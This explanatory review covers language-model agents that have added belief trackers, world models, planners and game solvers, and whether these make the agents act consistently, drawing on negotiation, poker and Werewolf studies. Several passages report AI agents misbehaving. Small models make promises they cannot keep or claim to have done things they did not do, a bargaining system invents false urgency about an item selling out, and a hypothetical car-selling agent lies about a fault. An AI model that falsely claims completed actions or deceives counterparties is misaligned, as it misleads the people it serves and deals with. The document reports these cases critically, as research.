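# Language Models with Added World Models and Planners, and Whether They Behave More Consistently

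## What is added to a language model, and what consistency means

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model works only from the text it is given, up to a fixed length called the context window, and does not separately store its earlier conclusions. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) point out in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that the model must reconstruct its earlier beliefs from the text at every turn, so those beliefs can easily shift.

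On its own, a language model can only produce text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a "stateless text-completion engine", which surrounding software turns into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps. That software is called a scaffold, though many engineers now say "harness". The simplest scaffold is a loop that takes in a message, calls the model, carries out the action the model has written, records the result and calls the model again. Most scaffolds also supply memory, tools and rules about what the agent may do without asking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as the model plus its harness.

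The scaffold greatly affects the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another.

Some developers give some of the decisions to a separate program. This program may track beliefs, predict consequences, search for a plan or solve a game, while the language model reads and writes the messages. Researchers have tried this approach in negotiation, persuasion, poker and games with hidden roles. The best-known example is Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy.

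### Selling a used car

Suppose an owner asks an agent to sell a car listed at $9,000, but would rather keep it than take less than $7,000. The agent has to answer a buyer who offers $6,500 and mentions having seen "a few others".

A belief tracker stores and updates an explicit estimate of facts the agent cannot see. Here, it reads the messages and estimates a 60% chance that the buyer knows a similar car is for sale nearby at a lower price.

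A world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, including how other people will respond. Here it predicts how likely the buyer is to accept each possible counter-offer. A planner then compares the possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Counter-offer | Gain over $7,000 | Chance of acceptance if the buyer knows | Chance if the buyer does not know | Expected gain |
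|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,500 | $1,500 | 10% | 60% | $450 |
| $8,000 | $1,000 | 40% | 70% | $520 |
| $7,600 | $600 | 70% | 80% | $444 |

The planner picks an offer of $8,000. The best offer would have been $7,600 if the tracker had assigned a 100% probability to the buyer knowing about the other car, and $8,500 if it had assigned 0%.

The table treats the buyer as a set of fixed odds, but buyers plan too. This one might turn down $8,000 because they expect the agent to lower the price again. A game solver is a planner for that situation. It works from a formal game, which consists of players, moves and a payoff function that gives each player a number for each outcome. It looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Once the planner or solver has chosen a price, the language model writes the message.

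Real bargaining systems have a similar structure. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built one for goods listed on Craigslist, including cars. A parser reduced each incoming message to a short code such as propose(price=150), a manager chose the next code, and a generator put it into words. They split the work because systems that learned strategy and wording together were hard to control and tended to produce repetitive or ungrammatical text when trained to win.

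*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, provided to thousands of sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A price extractor tracks the buyer's offers, a policy planner anticipates the buyer's next move and picks one of seven actions (such as countering, rejecting or closing the deal), and a generator writes the reply. In an automated evaluation, the full system closed 69% of deals, against 55% for the baseline. The price extractor alone reached 68%, so tracking the offers seems to account for most of the improvement. The planner is itself a language model, called separately with its own prompt, so an added component can differ from the main model more in its job than in the kind of software it is.

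### Three ways of joining the parts

The loosest way to add a component is to put its output into the model's prompt as advice, which the model does not have to follow. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a stronger model reads the whole history of a task and returns recommendations as text, but cannot use tools or submit the answer. *Tycho* (2026) takes a similar approach to puzzle games. A planner searches a world model written as a program, and the acting model receives the route as advice, one action at a time. A route that works in the program may still fail in the game, because the program may be wrong about moves nobody has tried. In the car sale, the prompt would contain a line recommending $8,000, and the model could still write $8,500.

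Alternatively, the component chooses and the model only puts the choice into words, as in He and colleagues' system. In a related design, the model also translates the situation into formal symbols at the start, and an outside solver computes a plan from them. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes this design from one in which the model writes the plan itself. The solver guarantees only that the plan is correct for the symbols. If the model mistranslates "I could maybe stretch to 7,200" as a firm offer, the solver will compute a plan based on a bid the buyer never made. The model can also make mistakes when putting the choice into words, such as offering free delivery when it was told only to propose $8,000.

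The third arrangement is a veto, in which the model writes freely and a component blocks or sends back what fails a test. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, built a checker for promises an agent has no means of keeping, such as a promise to send a reminder tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. With no tools and no description of their own limits, four small open models made such promises, or claimed to have already done what they were asked, in 46% of replies, compared with 4% for a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Having the checker flag bad replies for rewriting removed more of these failures than written instructions did, and caused fewer needless refusals. But a veto catches only what its designer thought to test for, so this checker would stop the car agent from promising a callback it cannot make but would miss a lie about the mileage.

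### Four senses of consistency

"Consistent" can mean at least four things for an agent, and an agent can have one without the others.

Belief-action consistency means that the agent takes the action that is best given its own recorded belief. If the tracker's 60% estimate makes $8,000 the best amount to ask for and the agent asks for $8,500, the agent is inconsistent.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of this. The paper distinguishes three causes of a bad action: the agent is wrong about the situation, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it has the right information and fails to use it. The belief-action gap measures only the failure to use information. It is the expected value of the best action under the agent's belief, minus the expected value, under the same belief, of the action it took. For the agent that asks for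 $8,500, the gap is $520 − $450 = $70.

A seller who could find out what the buyer knew before naming a price would expect to gain 0.6 × $420 + 0.4 × $900 = $612. The best offer under uncertainty has an expected gain $92 lower, and greater consistency can't recover that difference because it comes from missing information. Okcu and colleagues studied a simple grid maze, not a negotiation. They inferred the values from the agent's own choices, so their gap measures how far the agent departs from its own apparent preferences. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

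Consistency of reasoning with conclusion means that the agent's answer follows from its written reasoning. An agent that concludes in its reasoning that it should send $8,000 and then sends $8,500 is inconsistent in this sense. Even when the two match, Okcu and colleagues note that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Word-deed consistency means that the agent does what it told others it would do. If it promises to hold the car until Saturday and sells it to someone else on Friday, it has broken a commitment. Tang and colleagues distinguish this from an empty promise, which the agent could never have kept. For example, an agent that cannot take down the listing cannot hold the car. Testing for word-deed consistency requires actions that are distinct from speech. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a purely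 conversational model has no firm line between speaking and acting, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement to take as its real belief. Games and sales are easier to score because a move or a transfer of money shows what the agent did.

In the last sense, an agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when a situation recurs or is described in different words. A buyer who writes "lowest price?" and one who writes "what's the least you would take?" should get the same figure, other things being equal. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, ask for both stability under irrelevant changes and a different response to relevant ones. A buyer who mentions the cheaper car nearby has made a relevant change.

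Strong language models are already fairly consistent without added components. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases from medicine, social science and the hidden-role game Werewolf. They tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked 80% to 95% of the held-out answers correctly. It did much worse for weaker models. An added world model or planner therefore has to improve on a baseline that rises with each generation of models.

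None of the four kinds of consistency makes an agent good. A seller might believe the buyer has not heard about the failing gearbox, reason that silence will bring in another $1,000, say the car has never given any trouble, deliver it on the promised day, and treat every other buyer the same way. This seller is consistent in all four ways. The lie is about the car's past, so it breaks no promise about the future. He et al. trained their manager on three different rewards: the agent's own profit, an equal outcome for both sides, and the length of the conversation. The same generator could be used with any of them. Inconsistency can even be an improvement, if the planner's chosen action would cheat the buyer and the language model does not carry it out.

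### Commitment

The idea that an agent should stick to its plans is older than language models. It comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the three parts as ordinary software components. Beliefs store the system's information about its surroundings, desires store its objectives and their priorities, and intentions store its current course of action. Their main example was a system for sequencing aircraft arrivals, which was then being tested at Sydney airport.

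A system represents its intentions separately so that it can keep a plan until a stated condition ends it. This avoids both reconsidering everything at each step, which takes up time while the situation changes, and never reconsidering, which leads the system to carry out plans that no longer make sense. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal.

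*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes three kinds of commitment to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it would keep trying to sell a car that had been crushed. A single-minded agent also gives up once it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the goal, for instance because the owner has decided to keep the car. Together, these give the usual rule that an agent should keep a plan until it is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted.

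That rule is weaker than keeping one's word. If a richer buyer turns up on Friday, an open-minded seller may stop wanting the Saturday sale and drop it. The BDI rule allows this, even though it breaks the seller's promise to the first buyer. Tang and colleagues adopt a definition from later work, in which a commitment is something one party owes another within a set time, unless released. An agent can therefore follow the BDI rule and still break promises, unless its designer makes it count a promise as a reason to keep going.

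Several designers have applied BDI to language models. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules in the scaffold determine when to adopt a plan and when to reopen it. Lawton and colleagues built such an agent, with independent checks on each step. They argue that models contradict themselves and drop commitments because of how they are built, and that greater scale will not fix this. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with nothing to catch its errors, completes a 30-step task only about 4% of the time. Their own agent, running on a small model, answered only 9.4% of 53 questions from a benchmark for AI assistants in a single pass. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models are more coherent is evidence against the claim about scale, although they tested single decisions rather than long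 tasks.

### Two claims to test

In all these designs, the added components are meant to make an agent's social behavior more coherent and easier to check. An outsider can compare the offer with a stored estimate of what the buyer knows. Upreti and colleagues make the same case for world models, arguing that one kept outside the language model is a specific object developers can inspect when the agent does badly.

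The same components may also move value judgements into payoffs, weights and filters that get less testing than the language model. The table above counts dollars to the owner but includes no penalty for misleading the buyer. FishBargain, a system by Kong and colleagues, picks a persuasion tactic at random for each reply. One tactic is to create urgency by warning that the item may soon sell out, and the system can pick it whether or not anyone else wants the item. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this rule, and the usual documentation might not either. Gertler and colleagues find that the documents developers publish about their models and agents do not establish which scaffold configuration was in use during a run, and that AI laws in the European Union, Colorado and South Korea do not prescribe a common record of it.

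## Where an unaided language model departs from its own beliefs

How much a belief tracker or planner can add depends on how badly a language model does without one. Published figures for how often a model departs from its own beliefs range from under 1% of decisions to 95% of games, largely because researchers have measured different steps. An agent has to form a belief from the evidence, work out which action follows from that belief, and take that action. It can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

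### Beliefs inside the model

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies how models form beliefs and act on them. Three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played three games with hidden information. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt states the payoffs and lists the past rounds, and the model has to infer how often its opponent plays A. In a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest. In The Chameleon, a party game, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who does not know the word.

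As a language model reads text, it produces lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it computes the next word. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model chose its action. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, to predict a hidden fact such as an opponent's card. They tested the probe on fresh games and called its prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked the model about the same fact in words and called its answer the model's verbal belief.

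For four of the five hidden facts, the internal belief was more accurate than the stated one, so a model's answers can understate what it has inferred. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. They call the difference between the true fact and the model's belief the observation-belief gap.

A probe might compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden state. To check for this, the researchers trained a similar probe on the raw facts in the prompt. It predicted how often the opponent played A almost as well as the hidden-state probe did, since that takes little more than counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the hidden-state probe did well above chance. The model itself therefore seems to have computed the equilibrium and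 the opponent's type.

The models' beliefs became less accurate as the reasoning got longer. In one test, the opponent belonged to one of two types. When the types differed only in how often they played A, probes of the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as a game went on. Suppose one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between the actual changes in belief and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. The first and most recent rounds were also easier to read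 from Llama's hidden state than the middle ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating midway and cooperating again at the end.

### From belief to action

The belief-action gap in Sobotka and colleagues' study resembles the one Okcu and colleagues measured in a maze, except that the prompt states the payoffs, so researchers don't have to infer the model's goal. Sobotka and colleagues worked out the best response to each model's internal belief (the action with the higher expected payoff) and compared it with the model's play.

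The best response would have had a higher payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's belief was accurate enough to capture 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent, but its own play covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect choices. Verbal beliefs showed the same pattern.

The 95% figure overstates the problem. The comparison uses the probabilities the model gives to A and B, so a model that gives the right action 90% probability still counts as losing something. The 34.4% is a better guide to the size of the loss, but some of that loss has nothing to do with beliefs. Because the payoffs were random, in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so the model needs no belief about its opponent to choose well.

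The researchers altered the model's internal beliefs to test whether they affect its choice. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state, for example to push it toward a belief that the opponent held a high card. They then checked whether the model's play shifted to fit the new belief. In the A-or-B game, it did so in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance.

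Either the beliefs have only a weak influence on the choice, or the probe captures only part of what drives it. In the hardest version of the opponent-type test, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, even though its belief about the opponent's type was least readable there. It may have worked directly from the past moves and the payoffs.

Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but did not consistently raise their payoffs. It also reduced a bias toward the letter A. The model often gave the best action more than 90% probability when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. The model still favored A when the researchers swapped the labels.

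These models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, reported much more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias. Sobotka and colleagues compare payoffs for only one of the newer models, GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning. The best response to its verbal belief would have earned a higher payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

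### Stated decisions in poker

Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning, and whether the model then carries out that decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em.

The models almost always carried out the decision they had stated, but the measured rate of contradiction depended heavily on how Wang located that decision in the text. When Wang searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and usually took the last match, Haiku's action appeared to contradict its stated decision 26.4% of the time, and Flash-Lite's 22.0%. When the prompt asked for the decision on a separate labeled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the search, which often picked the wrong option when the reasoning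 weighed several. The labeled line is an easy test, though, because the model writes its action straight afterwards and mostly has to repeat itself.

Getting from the reasoning to the decision was harder. In a separate run, Wang had Haiku write out its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), the rule and its decision. The rule, given in the prompt, was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, because 0.42 is well above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku restated the rule correctly but called, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

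Haiku departed from Wang's reference action in 731 of 1,928 readable decisions. Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% came from a poor estimate of equity and 28.8% were close calls. The other 33.4%, or 218 decisions, misapplied the rule as in the example. That mistake accounted for only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

In 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications, the rule prescribed a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. Wang attributes this to hedging, arguing that mistakes in comparing numbers would make Haiku too bold in some cases and too cautious in others. But raising is the boldest option, so any departure from it is more cautious. The rule also prescribes raising very often. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule prescribes a raise with any hand above 5% equity. A good player would often check instead. Wang uses the rule as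 a fixed reference point and does not present it as optimal play.

Hedging seems to be part of the cause, because misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% when Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. Including the rule in the prompt without making the model write out each step did not reliably help any of the three models.

### Assigned attitudes in ultimatum games

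*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that models usually act in line with a position they have been given. The researchers ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. In each game, a proposer suggested how to split $10 and a responder accepted or refused, with up to five rounds to agree before both got nothing. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless and had it choose from a list of strategies. Fair agents opened with a fair proposal in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents with a greedy one in 896 of 899, and selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899.

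These results count against the idea that models generally ignore what they hold to be true or desirable, but the task was simple. The agent could match a greedy attitude with a strategy labeled greedy without inferring anything about the other player. The researchers call the attitudes beliefs, though greed is closer to a preference. The amounts of money fit the attitudes less well, since greedy proposers settled for 60% to 64% of the pot on average, while the researchers expected at least 70%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may soften extreme attitudes. However, their 70% norm is for opening proposals, and greedy proposers may simply have had to make concessions.

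The original analysis included combinations of attitude and strategy that never occurred in the games. After correcting this in October 2026, the researchers found that agents that chose a matching strategy also came closer to human norms in nearly every case. Three members of the team also rated whether the agents' reasoning fitted their assigned attitudes, and they often disagreed. For responders, GPT-4o's ratings had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.03).

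### Knowing what the other side wants

Turning a correct belief into a good move is harder in a longer negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents running Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each agent had its own random weights for these terms. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on using it as leverage. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition. In the table, 0 means a result no better than walking away and 1 means the agent's ideal deal.

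| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. Informed agents did notice what they were told. In their written reasoning, they identified the other side's priorities early, and by the halfway point informed buyers were right about them more than 70% of the time, though sellers improved more slowly.

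The sellers got little in return for their concessions. When a seller's offer moved toward something the buyer wanted, it usually made no gain on the seller's own top priorities. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the warranty or the interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior ended up with almost the same price as those who did not. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

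Cosentino and colleagues then made each agent write a trade plan before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals became no more efficient. In one exchange, the agents made offers that were each sensible but didn't build on each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. The main results for sellers held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, although its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's.

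Some of this accommodation may come from the prompt, which told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their minimum was better than none. It is also a failure mainly from the seller's point of view. The two sides' combined result rose from 1.096 when neither was informed to 1.148 when both were. A planner that made the seller negotiate harder could leave the buyer worse off.

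### Signals between agents

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can turn beliefs into movement and gaze as well as words. In a virtual room, an agent called Marie knows which of two boxes holds a treasure. Over ten rounds, she has to help or mislead a second agent through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. The researchers also varied whether Marie was supposed to reason about the second agent's beliefs. They predicted that the second agent would find the treasure unless Marie was both competitive and reasoning about its beliefs, since only then could she deceive it.

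Thirteen models each went through 200 trials. Eleven were vision-language models, which process images and text, and none of these reliably behaved as predicted. Most gave no clear signals through movement or gaze, and when one did, the other agent failed to respond. Several favored the same box wherever the treasure was. In one trial, an agent named Marie correctly said that the treasure was in the light box. The other agent acknowledged this, but its recorded preferences stayed at zero and it took a single step toward the dark box.

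PCM-LLM, the team's own system, matched the predictions in 70% to 92% of trials, depending on the condition. It represents beliefs outside the language model and plans the agent's movements with a separate program built for moving around a space. Yan and colleagues conclude that explicitly linking beliefs to actions may be enough for tasks of this kind. However, the models they compared it with had at most 15 billion parameters, and three of them mostly failed to reach either box. The comparison also cannot show how much the belief module contributed, because PCM-LLM has the planner as well.

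### What a separate component could fix

Giving a model a belief as text does not seem to be enough to make it act on that belief. Yan and colleagues gave every model a written record of its agent's beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues gave negotiators the other side's priorities, and Sobotka and colleagues wrote the model's internal belief into the prompt. None of these additions reliably improved play. A belief tracker that only adds its estimate to the prompt could therefore fail to close the belief-action gap.

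A tracker could still improve the belief itself. A few lines of code could count an opponent's moves and apply Bayes' rule, giving round 15 as much weight as round 1. But the code needs a description of how each type of opponent would behave. The researchers specified this in their games, whereas in a real conversation someone would have to estimate it.

When the payoffs are known, as in the A-or-B game, a planner could close most of the belief-action gap by playing the best response to the belief. A game solver could do something similar in poker. The car negotiation is harder because the seller can't tell from the buyer's priorities alone how the buyer will respond to a particular offer. The seller would need a world model to predict the responses and a planner to search through sequences of offers. Cosentino and colleagues recommend this kind of search but did not test it.

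Other failures may be fixable without an added component. Most of the mismatch between Haiku's stated decisions and its actions was a parsing error, a stricter prompt halved the number of misapplied rules, and the letter bias mostly disappeared in models that reasoned in writing. None of the five studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may have even smaller gaps. A program that enforced Wang's rule would remove the remaining misapplications, but it would also raise with almost any hand whenever nobody had bet.

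## Belief trackers that record what each person knows or hides

Each time a belief tracker receives an event, such as a sentence in a story, a vote or an offer, it updates its stored estimate of whatever the event bears on. It then passes a summary of the estimate to the language model, or to a program that acts on it. The model or program can use even an accurate estimate poorly. In Cosentino and colleagues' study, the car sellers had correct information about what the buyer wanted and still bargained badly.

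### Who saw the celery move

Alice puts some celery in a basket and leaves the room. Bob then moves the celery to a box. Asked in May 2023 where Bob thinks Alice will look for it, both ChatGPT and GPT-3 answered the box. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a tracker called SymbolicToM to correct mistakes like this one. Theory of mind ("ToM") is the ability to reason about what others believe.

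SymbolicToM stores beliefs as graphs, in which labeled links connect people, objects and places. One graph holds the true state of the story. There is a separate graph for each character's beliefs and for each nested belief, such as what Bob thinks Alice thinks.

Given the sentence about Bob moving the celery, a language model writes the result, "The celery is in the box", and a program adds it to the true graph as a link. The program then finds the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link. In these stories, that means everyone in the room. A classifier trained to spot contradictions identifies the old link between celery and basket, and the program deletes it. It also makes the same change in each belief graph whose characters all witnessed the event. Bob was the only witness, so his graph changes, but the celery is still in the basket in Alice's graph and in the graph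 of what Bob thinks Alice thinks.

To answer the question, the program selects that last graph and shortens the question to "Where is the celery?" It gives the language model only the story sentences that the graph represents. These leave out the sentence about the celery being moved, which could have misled the model.

On ToMi, a benchmark of similar stories, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's accuracy by 38 percentage points, to 92%. Sclar and colleagues also wrote longer stories that joined two such episodes. The tracker raised GPT-4's accuracy on these from 58% to 100%. A version of GPT-3 trained on the original stories scored 98.5% on those but 51% on the longer ones. The tracker lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on the longer stories from 86% to 76%.

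Rewording the stories caused more errors, because the classifier missed contradictions and the program extracted the wrong links. The rule for finding witnesses also works only in small spaces. Sclar and colleagues point out that it would make someone "in the USA" a witness to everything that happens there.

### Guessing what a partner wants

A link in one of these graphs is either present or absent, which suits an object's location better than a person's intentions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tracker called SToM (stochastic theory of mind) that assigns probabilities to several guesses about a conversation partner.

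Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a probability. After each of the partner's remarks, it estimates how likely that remark would be under each intention. The tracker multiplies each intention's probability by the estimate for that intention and rescales the results to add up to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a person asking about a used car might be looking to buy it today, collecting prices to use elsewhere, or passing the time. The tracker starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. The person then asks whether they could pick the car up tonight. If GPT-4o estimates the chance of that question at 0.6 for a serious buyer and 0.1 for each of the others, the probability of a serious buyer rises to 0.75 and each of the others falls to 0.125.

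SToM also calculates a confidence score, which is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when one intention has all the probability. In this example it rises from 0 to 0.33. The agent should ask questions when confidence is low and pursue its own goal when it is high. The probabilities go into the prompt of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which writes the reply.

Xia and colleagues tested the agent in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social scenarios where each side has a private goal. GPT-4o scored how well the agent achieved its goal, on a scale of 0 to 10. SToM raised the average from 6.71 to 7.32 across all 90 scenarios, but only from 5.90 to 5.93 on the 14 hardest.

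An agent told its partner's true intention scored 7.62 on the full set and 6.14 on the hard scenarios. SToM captured about two-thirds of the possible benefit on the full set and about an eighth on the hard scenarios. Knowing the true intention added only 0.24 points on the hard scenarios, so a better tracker could not have helped much there, and the harder part was using the information, as it was for the car sellers.

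SToM scored slightly higher overall than the agent that knew the truth (3.45 against 3.38, averaged across seven qualities of the conversation). Xia and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made SToM explore more. But SToM's prompts also told it to ask questions when unsure, and gaining knowledge is one of the seven qualities.

The source of the improvement is also unclear. GPT-4o supplied the tracker's guesses and likelihoods, played the partner and graded the result. It scored 8.19 on goals when used as the agent, so the small model may have benefited mainly from a stronger model's advice. Testing this would require a comparison in which GPT-4o gives advice without probabilities.

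### Keeping a running total of suspicion

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tracker in Werewolf, a hidden-role game, with nine agents all running deepseek-chat. Three agents were werewolves, who know one another and choose a victim each night. The village side had three ordinary villagers, a seer who can check one player each night, a witch who can save or poison someone, and a hunter who can shoot someone upon dying. During the day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to expel. The village wins if it eliminates all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

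For each agent, the tracker stores a probability for every role each other player might have. A claim to be the seer can raise two of these probabilities at once, since the speaker might be the real seer or a werewolf pretending. The tracker uses only events that the agent could have seen. It locks the probabilities for anything the agent knows for certain, such as who a werewolf's teammates are.

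The tracker works in log-odds. A probability of 3/8 means odds of 3 to 5, or 0.6, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, about −0.51. Each event changes the log-odds of a role by a simple product:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (evidence weight × direction × credibility)

The evidence weight depends on the type of event. The direction is positive if the event is evidence for the role and negative if it is evidence against it. Credibility is how much the agent currently trusts the speaker.

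An ordinary villager knows that three of the other eight players are werewolves, so suspicion of each starts at 3/8. Suppose someone accuses one of the eight, with an evidence weight of 1 and a direction of +1. If the accuser's credibility is 0.8, the log-odds rise to 0.29, a probability of about 0.57. If it is 0.2, they rise only to −0.31, or about 0.42. If the speaker with credibility 0.8 had defended the player instead, with a direction of −1, suspicion would have dropped to about 0.21. The program then rescales these figures so that the probabilities of all the player's possible roles add up to 1.

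Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Under Bayes' rule, this update is correct only if a trusted player is about 2.2 times as likely to accuse a werewolf as to accuse someone who is not one. Gao and colleagues set all three factors by hand instead of estimating such ratios from games. Their choice is partly a judgement about whose word should count, and they do not claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

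Language models discount speakers they distrust to some extent even without a tracker. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, showed 40 open models 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another. The models reported how much each message changed their suspicion of the target, on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion rose by 0.94 on average if the accuser was really a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. When it distrusted the accuser, the averages were 0.33 and 0.14.

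Among the largest models, an accusation from a distrusted werewolf slightly reduced suspicion of the target, by 0.12. This is sensible, since werewolves gain by getting villagers expelled. A credibility factor that never goes below zero cannot reproduce this effect, because it can weaken an accusation but not reverse it. The formula also shares the models' main weakness of giving almost full weight to accusations from a werewolf who has gained an agent's trust.

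### More village wins, little obedience

Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games in eight conditions. In some, the tracker ran but the agents never saw its output. In others, the prompt included a summary, such as the top suspects, with an instruction to treat it as a subjective signal. The four main conditions differed in who saw the summary.

| Who saw the tracker's beliefs | Games | Village wins | Actions matching the top belief |
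|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | not reported |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| Both sides | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |

The first and last conditions used the same 200 random seeds, so the researchers could compare the games in pairs. Showing everyone the beliefs turned 58 village losses into wins and 21 wins into losses, a difference far too large to be chance. The size of the gain is less certain. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last condition with many more games running at once, the village won only 30.0% of 100 games, even though the language model never failed to respond.

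When both sides saw the tracker's beliefs, the agents followed the top belief in only about 21% of decisions. That figure understates how far the village side followed the tracker, because it includes the werewolves, whose top suspect is usually a teammate they have good reason to spare. When only the village side saw the beliefs, the figure was 37.0%. The measure also counts only exact matches, so it misses cases where a belief narrowed an agent's options or made it speak more carefully.

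The villagers' beliefs were not very informative. In the village-only games, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. The tracker's average probability that a player was a werewolf was only four percentage points higher for actual werewolves than for everyone else.

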